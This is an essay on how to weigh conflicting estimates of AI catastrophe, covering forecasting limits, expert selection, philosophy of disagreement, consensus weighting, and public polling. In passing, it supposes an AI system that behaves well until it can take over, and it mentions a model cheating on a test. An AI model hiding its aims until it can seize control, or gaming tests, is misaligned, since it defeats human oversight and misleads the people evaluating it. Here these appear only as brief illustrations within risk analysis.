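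Some critics of AI risk forecasts argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to AI extinction has happened. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgment, which a forecaster can support only with a good record on other questions.

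Such a record can hardly test small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, one who always gives the true probability of an event and one who does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better score under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

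The claim is too strong if it covers every step towards catastrophe, because machine learning researchers know more than most people about what current systems can do, and safety researchers know more about how they misbehave. The claim is more convincing about the gap between 0.12% and 20%, because the adversarial collaboration traced much of that gap to outlooks that neither side could justify to the other. Hinton, who is among the worried, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and also that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to Harford. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times, thinks superforecasters are probably closer to the truth but that predictions vary so much "because we are clueless". One of the two estimates may still be right, but nobody knows which.

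Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies to sceptics' estimates. Neither a superforecaster's 0.38% nor the judgment that the risk is too small to bother with comes from a validated model. Anyone who uses the argument to dismiss safety researchers' estimates therefore has no grounds for replacing them with a low number.

One reply, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, is by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus who used to work at the Forecasting Research Institute. It proposes tracking who is right about AI in the short run, and giving less weight to dismissals of the risk from people whom AI progress repeatedly surprises. This is the same argument as the one for seed questions about AI, and it has the same weakness, since someone who predicts AI progress well may still judge the risk of disaster poorly.

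The essay also defends putting numbers on unique events, because numbers make disagreements easier to examine. In its example, a sceptic puts the risk at one in a million, gives a huge AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because the attack scenario alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. The mistake probably wasn't deliberate, but it supports the essay's point, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible".

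Tetlock is part of a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, that tries to get around the lack of past catastrophes. As Harford describes it, AI systems forecast AI-caused losses of different sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. Small losses will happen often enough to check the forecasts, and might reveal something about large ones, much as small asteroid impacts do. So far the AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The asteroid comparison works only if large AI disasters resemble small ones. A system that behaves well until it can take over would cause few small losses beforehand, so forecasting small losses accurately wouldn't show who was right about that danger.

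## Can reliable experts be picked without looking at their views on AI catastrophe?

Nobody can yet check whose estimate of AI catastrophe is right, so people often judge experts by whether they sound sensible. An expert who puts the risk at 90% sounds unhinged to someone who thinks it is 1%, and an expert whose estimate is far below the listener's own sounds complacent. This test is circular because we consult experts to learn how likely catastrophe is, and then choose them partly by how likely they say it is.

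Suppose an organiser polls the ten invented respondents from earlier, who answered 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%, and ignores any answer more than ten times higher or lower than the organiser's own. An organiser who starts at 0.5% keeps the six lowest answers and gets a mean of 2.3%. One who starts at 30% keeps the six highest and gets exactly 30%. Both may feel better informed after consulting six experts, but they have mostly recovered their own starting points.

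The circle depends on the claims that an expert's estimate is the only evidence of how well they judge catastrophe, and that we can assess the estimate only by comparing it with our own. If both were true, experts could never correct us. Neither is quite true, but for AI catastrophe both are close enough to make it hard for experts to correct us.

### Who counts as a safety leader?

The problem is easiest to see in groups that people join because they are worried. The 59 safety leaders whose mean estimate was 34% were guests at an invitation-only summit on existential security. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand is unlikely to build a career on reducing it, and so unlikely to be invited. The organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leans towards people who already thought these risks deserved dedicated work.

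The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit commented under the results that the organisers had selected guests heavily for one cluster of views, associated with effective altruism and a few shared offices. He guessed that this cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He also said that organisers of such a survey can reinforce the cluster's views by inviting people who broadly agree, recommending memos by its most prominent members, polling the guests, and presenting the answers as what the field's leaders think. One organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many guests had probably answered before reading them. The exchange was mainly about which risks deserve more effort, but the choice of guests also affects the probabilities.

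Richard Ngo, another researcher, listed five clusters that the label "safety leaders" should cover: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's circle, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning, people who study safety as a social and political problem, and Anthropic's circle. An attendee thought that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. Ngo was less worried about who was invited than about the word "leaders". He would call only a few people in each cluster thought leaders, and a gathering that large averages their views with everyone else's.

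If Kulveit's 30% is right and the missing 70% of the field has a mean estimate of m, the mean for the whole field is 0.3 × 34% + 0.7 × m. That is 17% if m is 10%, and 45% if m is 50%. Of Ngo's clusters, pause campaigners would probably raise the guests' mean and academic researchers would probably lower it. The guest list was selective, but it is hard to say whether that made the estimate too high or too low.

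Ngo suggested a better check on a guest list, which is whether the organisers invited each cluster's strongest critics of the consensus. This also means looking at people's views, but only to find dissenters in either direction. The check makes it harder for organisers to steer the result towards a number they favour, though somebody still has to decide what the clusters are.

People make the same mistake in reverse when they dismiss a group because its figure looks absurd. One reader concludes that the summit's guests are cranks because they average 34%, and another concludes that superforecasters can't have thought about AI-caused extinction because they put it at 0.38%. Either conclusion may be correct, but the figure alone doesn't support it unless the reader already knows roughly what the right figure is.

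### What an outsider can check

Philosophers have studied this problem in other subjects. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other, and lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use. All five are available for AI catastrophe, but the novice's own opinion about it can affect how they judge each one.

| Evidence | Use on AI catastrophe | How the novice's opinion can return |
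|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | See who answers objections and who avoids them | The novice counts an answer as good when its conclusion seems right |
| Agreement from other experts | Count supporters on each side | The novice decides who is expert enough to count |
| Ratings and credentials | Compare degrees, posts and reputations | The novice picks which institutions to trust |
| Interests and biases | Ask who gains from which answer | The novice notices bias mostly on the other side |
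| Track record | Score the experts on questions with known answers | The novice chooses which questions are relevant |

Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from a debate without following the technical points. If one expert always has a reply to the other's evidence and the other never does, the first probably knows more. He warns that speed and polish are poor signs of expertise, because well-coached witnesses have them too. This test does little to separate the two sides on AI risk, since both groups in the adversarial collaboration described earlier knew each other's case well.

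Counting supporters works when experts mostly agree. Hanania argues that an outsider can usually trust a consensus, but that the researchers in these surveys can't agree on anything. In a 2022 chart he discusses, estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 run from 0.1% to 100%, spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Where one side does have more supporters, Goldman warns that a thousand followers who believe whatever their guru believes are no better evidence than the guru alone. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* (2006) that the principle behind this example isn't true in general. One reason to agree with Coady is that followers may have had good grounds for choosing their guru, in which case each choice is a little extra evidence.

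Credentials also reflect agreement with the people who grant them. According to Goldman, established authorities certify trainees who have mastered the methods and accepted the propositions that those authorities consider fundamental. This is less of a problem in machine learning, because outsiders can see that the field's products work, and universities don't refuse doctorates over a student's p(doom). But a doctorate certifies skill at building models, not at judging the risk of catastrophe. A reputation in AI safety is more relevant, but the people who confer it mostly think the danger is serious.

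Goldman also separates two senses of "expert". A strong expert holds mostly true beliefs about a field's main questions. A weak expert knows the evidence, the arguments and what prominent people think of them, but may still be wrong about the answer. Nobody can pick out strong experts on AI catastrophe without knowing how likely it is. Weak experts are much easier to find, because an organiser could set a short quiz on the main arguments from each side and leave out people who fail, whatever probability they give. The questions would need to be chosen carefully, because a quiz on instrumental convergence would remove many academics, while one on how governments handled earlier dangerous technologies might remove many safety researchers.

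*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a more recent paper, is more pessimistic. Novices are badly placed to settle a dispute between experts on their own, and the paper doubts that judging the experts' reliability will dependably leave them better off. If so, an official with no background in AI should plan for the possibility that either camp is right instead of trying to identify the better one.

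### When two people disagree about everything nearby

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, starts from a simpler case, in which you and a friend study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. He argues that your confidence in being right should match the chance you would have given yourself, before thinking the question through, of being right if the two of you disagreed in this way. If you would have said 50%, you should now think the two of you equally likely to be right.

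He argues for this with horse races. Suppose you and a friend judge a series of close finishes, and you have no reason to think either of you is the better judge. Suppose also that it is still reasonable for you to be 70% confident of being right whenever you disagree. After 20 disagreements, you would expect to have been right in 14 of them. You could be about 95% sure that you had judged more of those races correctly than your friend, without ever learning who won. That is absurd, because disagreeing with somebody doesn't show that they made most of the mistakes.

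Elga says the rule doesn't require people to give up nearly every controversial belief, even though they all have clever friends who disagree. His example is Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also argued about whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of it. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be the one who gets it wrong. Beth can reason the same way about Ann.

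Elga argues that if Ann treated the whole cluster of issues as one big disagreement and set all of it aside, too little of her outlook would be left for her to have any definite opinion of Beth's judgment. You can say what you would think of a celebrity if you ignored the tabloids, but not if you ignored the existence of the Earth.

The argument applies to AI risk only if there are linked issues, each side thinks the other is wrong about most of them, and no common ground remains once those issues are set aside. The adversarial collaboration found linked issues, such as how quickly the world can change. The two groups disagreed by about four centuries on when AI would become the main force shaping the future, so each side probably thinks the other is wrong about these issues.

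The claim that the two groups lack common ground is much less convincing. Both thought powerful AI likely by 2100, and their estimates of severe harm over a thousand years were fairly close. Both also respect evidence that will arrive in the next few years, such as what AI systems can do by 2030. Elga accepts that people who share much of their outlook may have to count each other as peers, or nearly so, and give real weight to each other's conclusions. On his argument, the worried and the sceptical may therefore discount each other's views somewhat, but not ignore them.

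He also explains when you can dismiss an estimate that looks insane. Suppose you and a friend split the bill for a modest dinner, and you work out that each share is $28 while your friend says $280. You can be confident that your friend is wrong, because you would have agreed beforehand that an answer this absurd was probably a mistake. But if your friend finds $28 just as absurd, and each of you had to back down in about half of your past disputes like this, you have no more reason to trust your answer than your friend's. The AI dispute resembles this second version, since sceptics find 20% wild and worried people find 0.12% reckless, but there is no record of past disputes. There is also no shared sense of roughly what the answer should be, as there is for what a modest dinner costs.

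### Setting your own reasoning aside

Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, sets out a rule called Independence. Under this rule, when you assess someone's opinion on a claim to decide whether to revise your own, you shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind your own opinion. This stops people from arguing "she disagrees with me, but I'm right, so she's wrong and I can ignore her". Christensen points out that anyone free to argue this way could dismiss a whole field of experts.

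An organiser following the rule would set aside their own reasoning about AI catastrophe when rating respondents. They could still consider how much respondents know about the evidence, whether their answers are consistent, and how they score on seed questions, though seed questions only partly solve the problem because of the limits described earlier.

The independence rule bars dismissing people because of their answer, but it doesn't settle how much weight each person gets. That needs another premise. Lord's *From Independence to Conciliationism: An Obituary* quotes the usual one, that if your independent assessment gives you strong reason to think the other person equally likely to have read the evidence correctly, you should move a long way towards their view. On AI catastrophe, an independent assessment rarely gives strong reason for any view about who is more reliable. An organiser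 may have no good grounds for rating a superforecaster below a safety researcher, or for rating them equal.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that rules like this make the evidence irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, while an equally respected colleague misreads it and says 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, and the correct reading gets no extra weight. The result is worse if both misread the evidence. If one says 70% and the other 90%, they settle on 80%, although the evidence supports 20%.

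Christensen replies that the rule covers only one piece of evidence, the other person's opinion. People who misread the original evidence still have a reason to reread it properly, and agreeing with each other doesn't make their answer reasonable. The person who started at 20% did nothing wrong by moving, because reasonable people sometimes have misleading evidence. His reply protects the rule, but Kelly's example is still a fair warning about pooled estimates, because pooling doesn't remove a mistake that everyone shares.

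Other philosophers have looked for exceptions. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples to Christensen's wording and proposes a narrower version. Some argue that you may use your own reasoning about a dispute if it also explains why the other person finds the wrong answer plausible. If you have spotted that a puzzle is a trick question, for example, you can see why your friend fell for it. In the dispute over AI risk, both sides have such explanations. Worried people say that sceptics extrapolate from a past that can't contain an extinction, and sceptics say that worried people have spent years among colleagues who share their fears. Because each side can explain the other's supposed mistake, an explanation helps show who is right only if somebody can check it separately.

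### Using an estimate as evidence about the person

It would also be a mistake to ignore people's estimates completely when judging their reliability. Somebody who puts extinction at 5% and "extinction or permanent disempowerment" at 2% has contradicted themselves, and an organiser can mark them down for it without having any opinion about AI. Somebody who is certain that AI will kill everyone within a week is also a poor judge. Bayes' theorem gives a fairly exact answer to when it is fair to infer someone's reliability from their estimates.

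Suppose you are 95% confident of some disputed claim about AI. You meet an expert who is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning right 50% of the time. The expert says the claim is false. If h is your confidence in the claim, the probability that the expert is good becomes:

(0.9 − 0.8h) / (1.4 − 0.8h)

If you are 95% confident in a claim (h = 95%) and the expert denies it, your trust in the expert falls from 50% to 22%. Your confidence in the claim also falls. An expert of this kind would deny a false claim 70% of the time and a true one 30% of the time, so your odds drop from 19 to 1 to about 8 to 1, and your confidence from 95% to 89%. You can legitimately use the expert's opinion as evidence about the expert here, because you also count it as evidence against the claim.

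The reasoning becomes circular if you lower your trust in the expert to 22% because they deny the claim, then use that figure to weigh the denial as if you had arrived at it independently. Your confidence in the claim falls only to 93%, because you have counted the same disagreement twice in your own favour. The difference this makes is small with one expert but very large with ten who all deny the claim independently.

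| What you do with each denial | Your confidence after one | After ten |
|---|---|---|
| Let it count once, against both the expert and the claim | 89% | 0.4% |
| Mark the expert down first, then count the denial | 93% | 36% |
| Dismiss the expert | 95% | 95% |

Someone who reasons correctly also comes to trust the experts more. After ten experts deny the claim, it is almost certainly false, so each of them was probably right, and the probability that a given expert is good rises to about 64%.

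The source of the 95% also matters. If it comes from the reasoning that the expert disputes, Christensen's rule requires you to set it aside. If that leaves you at 50%, the formula also gives 50%, so you learn nothing from the denial about whether the expert is good. You can use the 95% if it comes from facts that you both accept. Somebody who denies that AI systems can write working programs is a poor guide to AI risk, and people on both sides would say so. Somebody who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1% or 50% hasn't denied anything that everyone else accepts.

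### Is AI catastrophe a cognitive island?

*Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (Nguyen 2020) describes the fields where this problem is worst. In some fields anyone can see whether an expert is good, for example by giving a supposed axe-thrower an axe and a target. Other fields are "subtle", meaning that outsiders can't tell good work from bad, as with proofs in number theory. Outsiders can still trust a subtle field if it is linked to one they can check. People who can't follow particle physics can see that nuclear reactors work, and nuclear engineers rely on particle physicists. A "cognitive island" is a subtle field with no such link, so only experts can recognise an expert. Nguyen suggests morality and aesthetics as likely examples.

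Estimates of AI catastrophe are subtle: an outsider can't tell a good one from a bad one, and the only decisive test is the catastrophe itself. But they are only partly isolated from things outsiders can check. Anyone can see that an AI system has written a program that runs, and most people can understand a report that a model cheated on a test. Claims about how fast AI is improving and how current systems misbehave are therefore linked to things outsiders can check, while claims about what a far more capable system would want, or how governments would react to it, mostly aren't. Nguyen calls domains like this, which are hard to check but not entirely isolated, "cognitive swamps".

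Some philosophers conclude that expert advice is useless on an island, a subject where it takes expertise to recognise experts, because novices can't identify good advisers and experts don't need them. Nguyen disagrees, since most people who want advice are somewhere in between, and a partly competent person can recognise someone better. If an adviser keeps raising arguments you hadn't thought of, and considering them keeps changing your mind, you have good reason to rate the adviser above yourself. An organiser could apply this by asking respondents who on the other side has persuaded them to change their minds about something. People often named by their opponents would deserve extra weight, and the organiser wouldn't need to judge any estimate.

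Nguyen thinks a "public licence", a way of certifying experts that everybody accepts, is impossible on a cognitive island. People with different starting points will choose different experts, or agree on the list and trust different names on it. Libertarians and progressives, for example, may agree on who the economists are and still believe different ones. Both camps are therefore unlikely to accept an AI panel as a referee if somebody picked it by judging who is wise. They might accept one picked by a procedure they agreed to before knowing the result, such as drawing names at random from two lists.

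People who rely on their own judgment to pick experts risk what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. This requires that they depend on others to check their beliefs, choose those others using the same beliefs, and have no independent way to catch a mistake. Someone who starts with a 30% estimate of catastrophe finds the advisers who say 30% most perceptive, hears their view confirmed, and becomes surer of it, as does someone who starts at 0.1% and picks different advisers. Neither is lazy or dishonest, so telling people to be more open-minded may not help. Nguyen also considers listening to everyone without filtering, and reports that in one philosopher's computer simulations this worked only if confident people were more likely to be right; otherwise, the most entrenched beliefs prevailed.

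### Letting experts weight one another

An organiser could let the experts choose the weights. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed such a method in 1974, and Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner later defended a similar one as a route to rational consensus. Each expert divides a total weight of one among all the experts, including themselves. They then replace their own credence with the weighted average of everyone's, and the group repeats this step until the credences stop changing.

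Suppose camp A puts the risk at 30% and gives camp B a weight of 0.1, keeping 0.9 for itself. Camp B puts the risk at 1% and gives camp A a weight of 0.05. After one round, A's estimate is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 1% = 27.1%, and B's is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%. The table shows later rounds, and the same process with B giving A a weight of 0.2.

| Round | A, if B gives A 0.05 | B, if B gives A 0.05 | A, if B gives A 0.2 | B, if B gives A 0.2 |
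|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 1% | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 2.5% | 27.1% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 24.6% | 3.7% | 25.1% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 14.5% | 8.8% | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| Final | 10.7% | 10.7% | 20.3% | 20.3% |

There is a short way to get the final figure. Let a be the weight that A gives B, and b the weight that B gives A. The sum b × (A's credence) + a × (B's credence) stays the same in every round, because whatever one term loses the other gains. At the end both camps hold the same credence P, so:

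P = (b × 30% + a × 1%) / (a + b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the estimate is 1.6% / 0.15, or 10.7%. With b = 0.2, it is 6.1% / 0.3, or 20.3%. The estimate nearly doubles only because camp B has become more trusting, without anyone learning anything about AI.

By the same formula, the final estimate depends only on the ratio of the two weights. If A gives B a weight of only 0.001 and B gives A 0.0005, they still end at 10.7%, although it takes about 460 rounds just to halve the gap. If A gives B no weight and B gives A even a little, both end at A's 30%. A camp that gives the other no weight therefore keeps its own estimate and brings the other camp to it, unless both do this, in which case they never agree.

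Lehrer and Wagner argue that the process should be repeated because an expert who respects a colleague a little, and still refuses to move, is treating the colleague's opinion as worthless. This argument is reasonable for the first round but weaker for later ones, because B's 2.5% after the first round contains no new evidence. It mixes A's own opinion with B's original 1%, which A has already taken into account.

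The method also moves the circularity into the weights. Camp B probably gives A a weight of only 0.05 because it thinks 30% is far too high, and Christensen's rule forbids that reasoning. An organiser could ask the experts to set their weights before anyone reveals a credence, but people who work on AI risk usually know roughly what the others think.

The adversarial collaboration shows what the method might do with real people. The worried group's median started at 25% and moved about a fifth of the way to the sceptics' median. The sceptics' median started at 0.10% and moved less than a thousandth of the way towards the worried group's. If those shifts measured the weight each group gives the other, repeated averaging would end at about 0.2%, or at about 0.9% on a log-odds scale, where the sceptics' small rise counts for more. The shifts are a poor measure of trust, because many participants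 had other reasons for changing their numbers. But even if they were a perfect measure, the final estimate would be close to the sceptics' mainly because the sceptics hardly moved, and the averaging would give the same result whether they held firm because they were right or because they were stubborn.

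## Should the public's estimates be included?

In DeGroot's model, the experts give weight only to one another, so nobody outside the panel affects the result. Most published estimates of AI catastrophe also leave out the public, although a catastrophe would kill or disempower them along with the experts.

The epistemic argument for including the public's estimates is that they would make the pooled estimate more accurate. The democratic argument is that people who bear a risk should have a say in how it is judged, even if they don't judge it especially well. A record of bad public forecasts would undermine the first argument but barely affect the second.

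### Can a large crowd make up for knowing less?

The oldest argument that it can is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each of n voters independently picks the correct one with probability p. If n is odd, the probability that the majority is right is the sum, over every k larger than n/2, of:

C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

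Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. With 1,001 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the expected number of correct votes is about 551, with a standard deviation of 15.7. The majority is wrong only if 500 or fewer vote correctly. That is 3.2 standard deviations below the expected number and has a probability of about 0.07%.

| Voters | Majority correct if each is right 55% of the time | Majority correct if each is right 45% of the time |
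|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

On these assumptions, a crowd can be right more often than a better-informed panel. A majority of 61 experts who are each right 60% of the time is correct about 94% of the time, which is less often than a majority of the 1,001 amateurs who are each right 55% of the time.

The advantage disappears if the voters aren't independent. By the formula given earlier, a correlation of 0.2 between voters would make either group equivalent to only about five independent people. The amateurs' majority would then be right about 59% of the time and the experts' about 68%. People who learn about AI from the same films, headlines and politicians probably make many of the same mistakes.

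The theorem also doesn't show which column of the table applies. If the average person is slightly worse than a coin toss on some question about AI, asking enough people makes a wrong majority almost certain. The theorem is also about votes rather than credences, so an organiser would first have to ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the risk is above 10%. The philosopher David Estlund, who defends democracy partly on the grounds that it tends to make good decisions, spends a chapter of *Democratic Authority* (2008) arguing that the jury theorem doesn't help his case.

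### Does diversity beat ability?

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, rely on a different result, by Lu Hong and Scott Page. They take it to show that a diverse group will be more accurate than a less diverse one, even if the diverse group's members are individually less accurate. They also cite the political theorist Hélène Landemore's argument that inclusive democracies should, on average, make better choices than a wise few.

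In a 2004 paper, Hong and Page simulated agents searching for the highest value on a ring of 2,000 points. Each agent had its own rule for how many steps ahead to look, and a group kept searching from the best point found so far until no member could improve on it. Ten agents picked at random did better, on average, than the ten best individual searchers. The best searchers had similar rules, so they got stuck in the same places.

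The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem accompanying the simulation adds little to its assumptions. One of these is that at every point short of the best, some agent can find an improvement. Patrick Grim and colleagues reran the simulation in 2019 on less random landscapes, where a rule that works in one place tends to work elsewhere. They found the result was sensitive to this change and warned against reading it too broadly.

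A more basic problem with applying the result to AI catastrophe is that nobody can recognise a better probability of extinction when somebody proposes one. Hong and Page's agents know when they have reached a higher point, so one member's discovery helps everyone. The result is a reasonable argument for letting a wider range of people look for overlooked dangers, since an electrician or a nurse may notice a way for things to go wrong that computer scientists have missed but can check. It doesn't show that averaging in the wider group's probabilities would help.

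Whether averaging helps depends on the direction of the errors. Let e be the error of the experts' pooled estimate, d the error of the public's, and w the weight on the public. The error of the combined estimate is:

e + w·(d − e)

Giving the public a small weight therefore improves the estimate unless the public errs in the same direction as the experts and by more. Suppose the right answer is 10% and the experts say 20%. If the public says 5%, giving it a fifth of the weight moves the estimate to 17%, closer to the right answer. If the public says 35%, the same weight moves the estimate to 23%, further from it.

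### How the public forecasts AI

The best comparison comes from LEAP's question about a major AI-driven harm event by 2050. The public put the probability at 35%, well below the experts' 62% and the superforecasters' 70%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of happening by 2035. Half of the experts' 62% is 31%, so their probability for 2035 is close to the public's for 2050.

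Nobody knows yet whether the experts or the public are right, and the outcome will be only weak evidence. The experts put the chance of an event before 2050 at 62% and the public put it at 35%, so an event would favour the experts by about 1.8 to one, and no event would favour the public by about 1.7 to one.

On questions that have already resolved, educated members of the public did far worse than the XPT's participants. The experts' forecasts of AI progress were too low, and the public usually expects even less progress than they do. If that pattern holds, the public's errors are in the same direction as the experts' but larger, which is the only case where including the public's estimates makes a forecast worse.

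On extinction, though, the public gives higher probabilities than most specialists. An earlier survey asked Americans for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The median answer was about 15%, although the most common was about 1%. In the XPT, AI specialists gave 3% and superforecasters 0.38%. Including the public would therefore lower a pooled estimate for accidents and raise one for extinction.

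The two public figures are also hard to reconcile. They make a disaster that might kill 50 people only 2.3 times as likely as the death of everyone, compared with about 180 times for superforecasters. The comparison is rough because the surveys had different respondents, years and deadlines. But it suggests that many people don't lower their estimates much as the outcome becomes more extreme, and averaging over a large sample won't remove that error.

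### What the polls measure

Most polls don't ask for a probability. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults in April how concerned they were about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race, and repeated the question that November. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov poll that asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity.

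Several more surveys appeared in 2026. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of registered voters. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) covers a POLITICO survey conducted just after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of September. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*.

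| Date | Respondents | What they said about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that it will end the human race | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 adults | Same | 43% |
| October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | 3,008 voters | Likely that humanity goes extinct because of it | 27% |
| September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that it destroys humanity | 63% |
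| September 2026 | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival | 73% |
| October 2026 | Adults | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

The last four rows come from the same country within about five months, yet the share ranges from 27% to 73%. Opinion may have shifted during September, but most of the range probably comes from the wording. Somebody who thinks extinction has a 2% chance can truthfully say both that they are "very concerned" about it and that it isn't likely. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) shows the same effect. In its May 2023 poll, 61% agreed that AI could threaten civilisation, a month after YouGov's 46%.

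Public concern about AI looks smaller when surveys also cover other causes of extinction. YouGov found in April 2023 that at least four other causes concerned more Americans than AI did. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents could pick up to three likely causes of extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name three causes without prompting. About 9% of British adults mentioned AI, roughly as many as mentioned natural disasters.

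These shares are proportions of people, not probabilities of catastrophe. If 27% of people say "likely", then 27% hold a credence above whatever they take "likely" to mean. When a share s of people is above a threshold t, the average credence can be anywhere from s·t to s + (1 − s)·t. If "likely" means more than 50%, the average is between 13.5% and 63.5%, and the poll shows only that the median is no higher than 50%.

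For instance, if 27 people say 60% and 73 say 1%, their average is about 17%. If the 27 say 100% and the 73 say 45%, the average is about 60%. A pollster would report both groups as "27% think extinction is likely".

Polls with several verbal categories seem more informative, but someone has to convert the words into probabilities. In the POLITICO survey, 17% of Americans called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The table applies three invented sets of probabilities to those answers.

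| Answer | Share | First reading | Second reading | Third reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 95% | 95% | 20% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Everyone else | 37% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average credence | | 32% | 19% | 6% |

A 10% chance of everyone dying is surely a significant risk, so the second reading is at least as natural as the first. The third assumes that many people who choose "almost certain" are expressing alarm rather than estimating the probability at 95%.

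There is some evidence that people who call extinction likely don't seriously expect it. In The Argument's survey, 27% of voters called extinction likely, but only about 2% both called it likely and ranked AI among their two most important issues. SmarterArticles points out that about 300 people attended what the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever about AI safety, in London in February 2026. People who seriously expected to die would presumably behave differently, although some may think the danger is decades away or that protest is useless. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see the effects in their own lives.

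Politics also affects the answers. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that since 2023, concern has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) adds that 53% of Democrats call the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. AI systems changed in the same way for everybody, so the divergence suggests that people are partly following political leaders, one of whom, President Trump, has called the warnings a hoax. That is another reason to doubt that errors in the public's estimates are independent.

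*AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, an article in Talking Points Memo, responds to the POLITICO result by saying that majority opinion isn't a good proxy for reality on this issue. That is a fair objection to percentages of respondents like these, but it is less persuasive against a survey that asks a random sample for numerical estimates, specifies the event and the deadline, and checks the answers for consistency.

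### A say for the people at risk

The democratic argument for including the public's estimates doesn't depend on the public forecasting well. Cremer and Kemp argue that avoiding extinction is a communal project, so excluding anyone's views from it requires a compelling reason. They describe the study of existential risk as concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and as heavily funded by billionaires. They borrow Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce.

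The same complaint is now part of American politics. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Senator Bernie Sanders saying that the public has had "virtually no input into the AI revolution". In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Estlund gives a philosophical basis for this argument. He thinks it is a fallacy to infer that someone who knows better should be in charge. On his account, authority over other people has to be justifiable to every reasonable point of view among them, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. So even if safety researchers or superforecasters were provably the best judges of AI risk, that wouldn't give them the right to decide how much of it everyone else must bear.

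But Estlund also denies that people who lose a vote have to believe the majority was right. They only have to comply with the result. A vote to pause AI development could bind an official who believes that most voters greatly overestimate the danger.

The main objection is that democratic standing gives people a say in which risks are acceptable, but not in how likely those risks are. Airline passengers are entitled to refuse a flight with a 1% chance of crashing, but they can't lower the chance to 0.1% by voting. Adding the public's numbers to a pool treats a right to decide as evidence. Many Americans seem to accept a division like this. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that people would give science 57% of the focus in public policy debates about AI, and the public's values 42%.

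Using the public's estimates of both probability and loss can count the same fear twice. Suppose experts put a risk at 2%, while the public, which dreads it, puts it at 10% and thinks the loss would be three times as bad as officials had assumed. If the government uses only the public's view of the loss, the expected harm triples. If it also uses the public's probability, the expected harm rises by a factor of 15, although part of the 10% may come from the same dread already counted in the loss.

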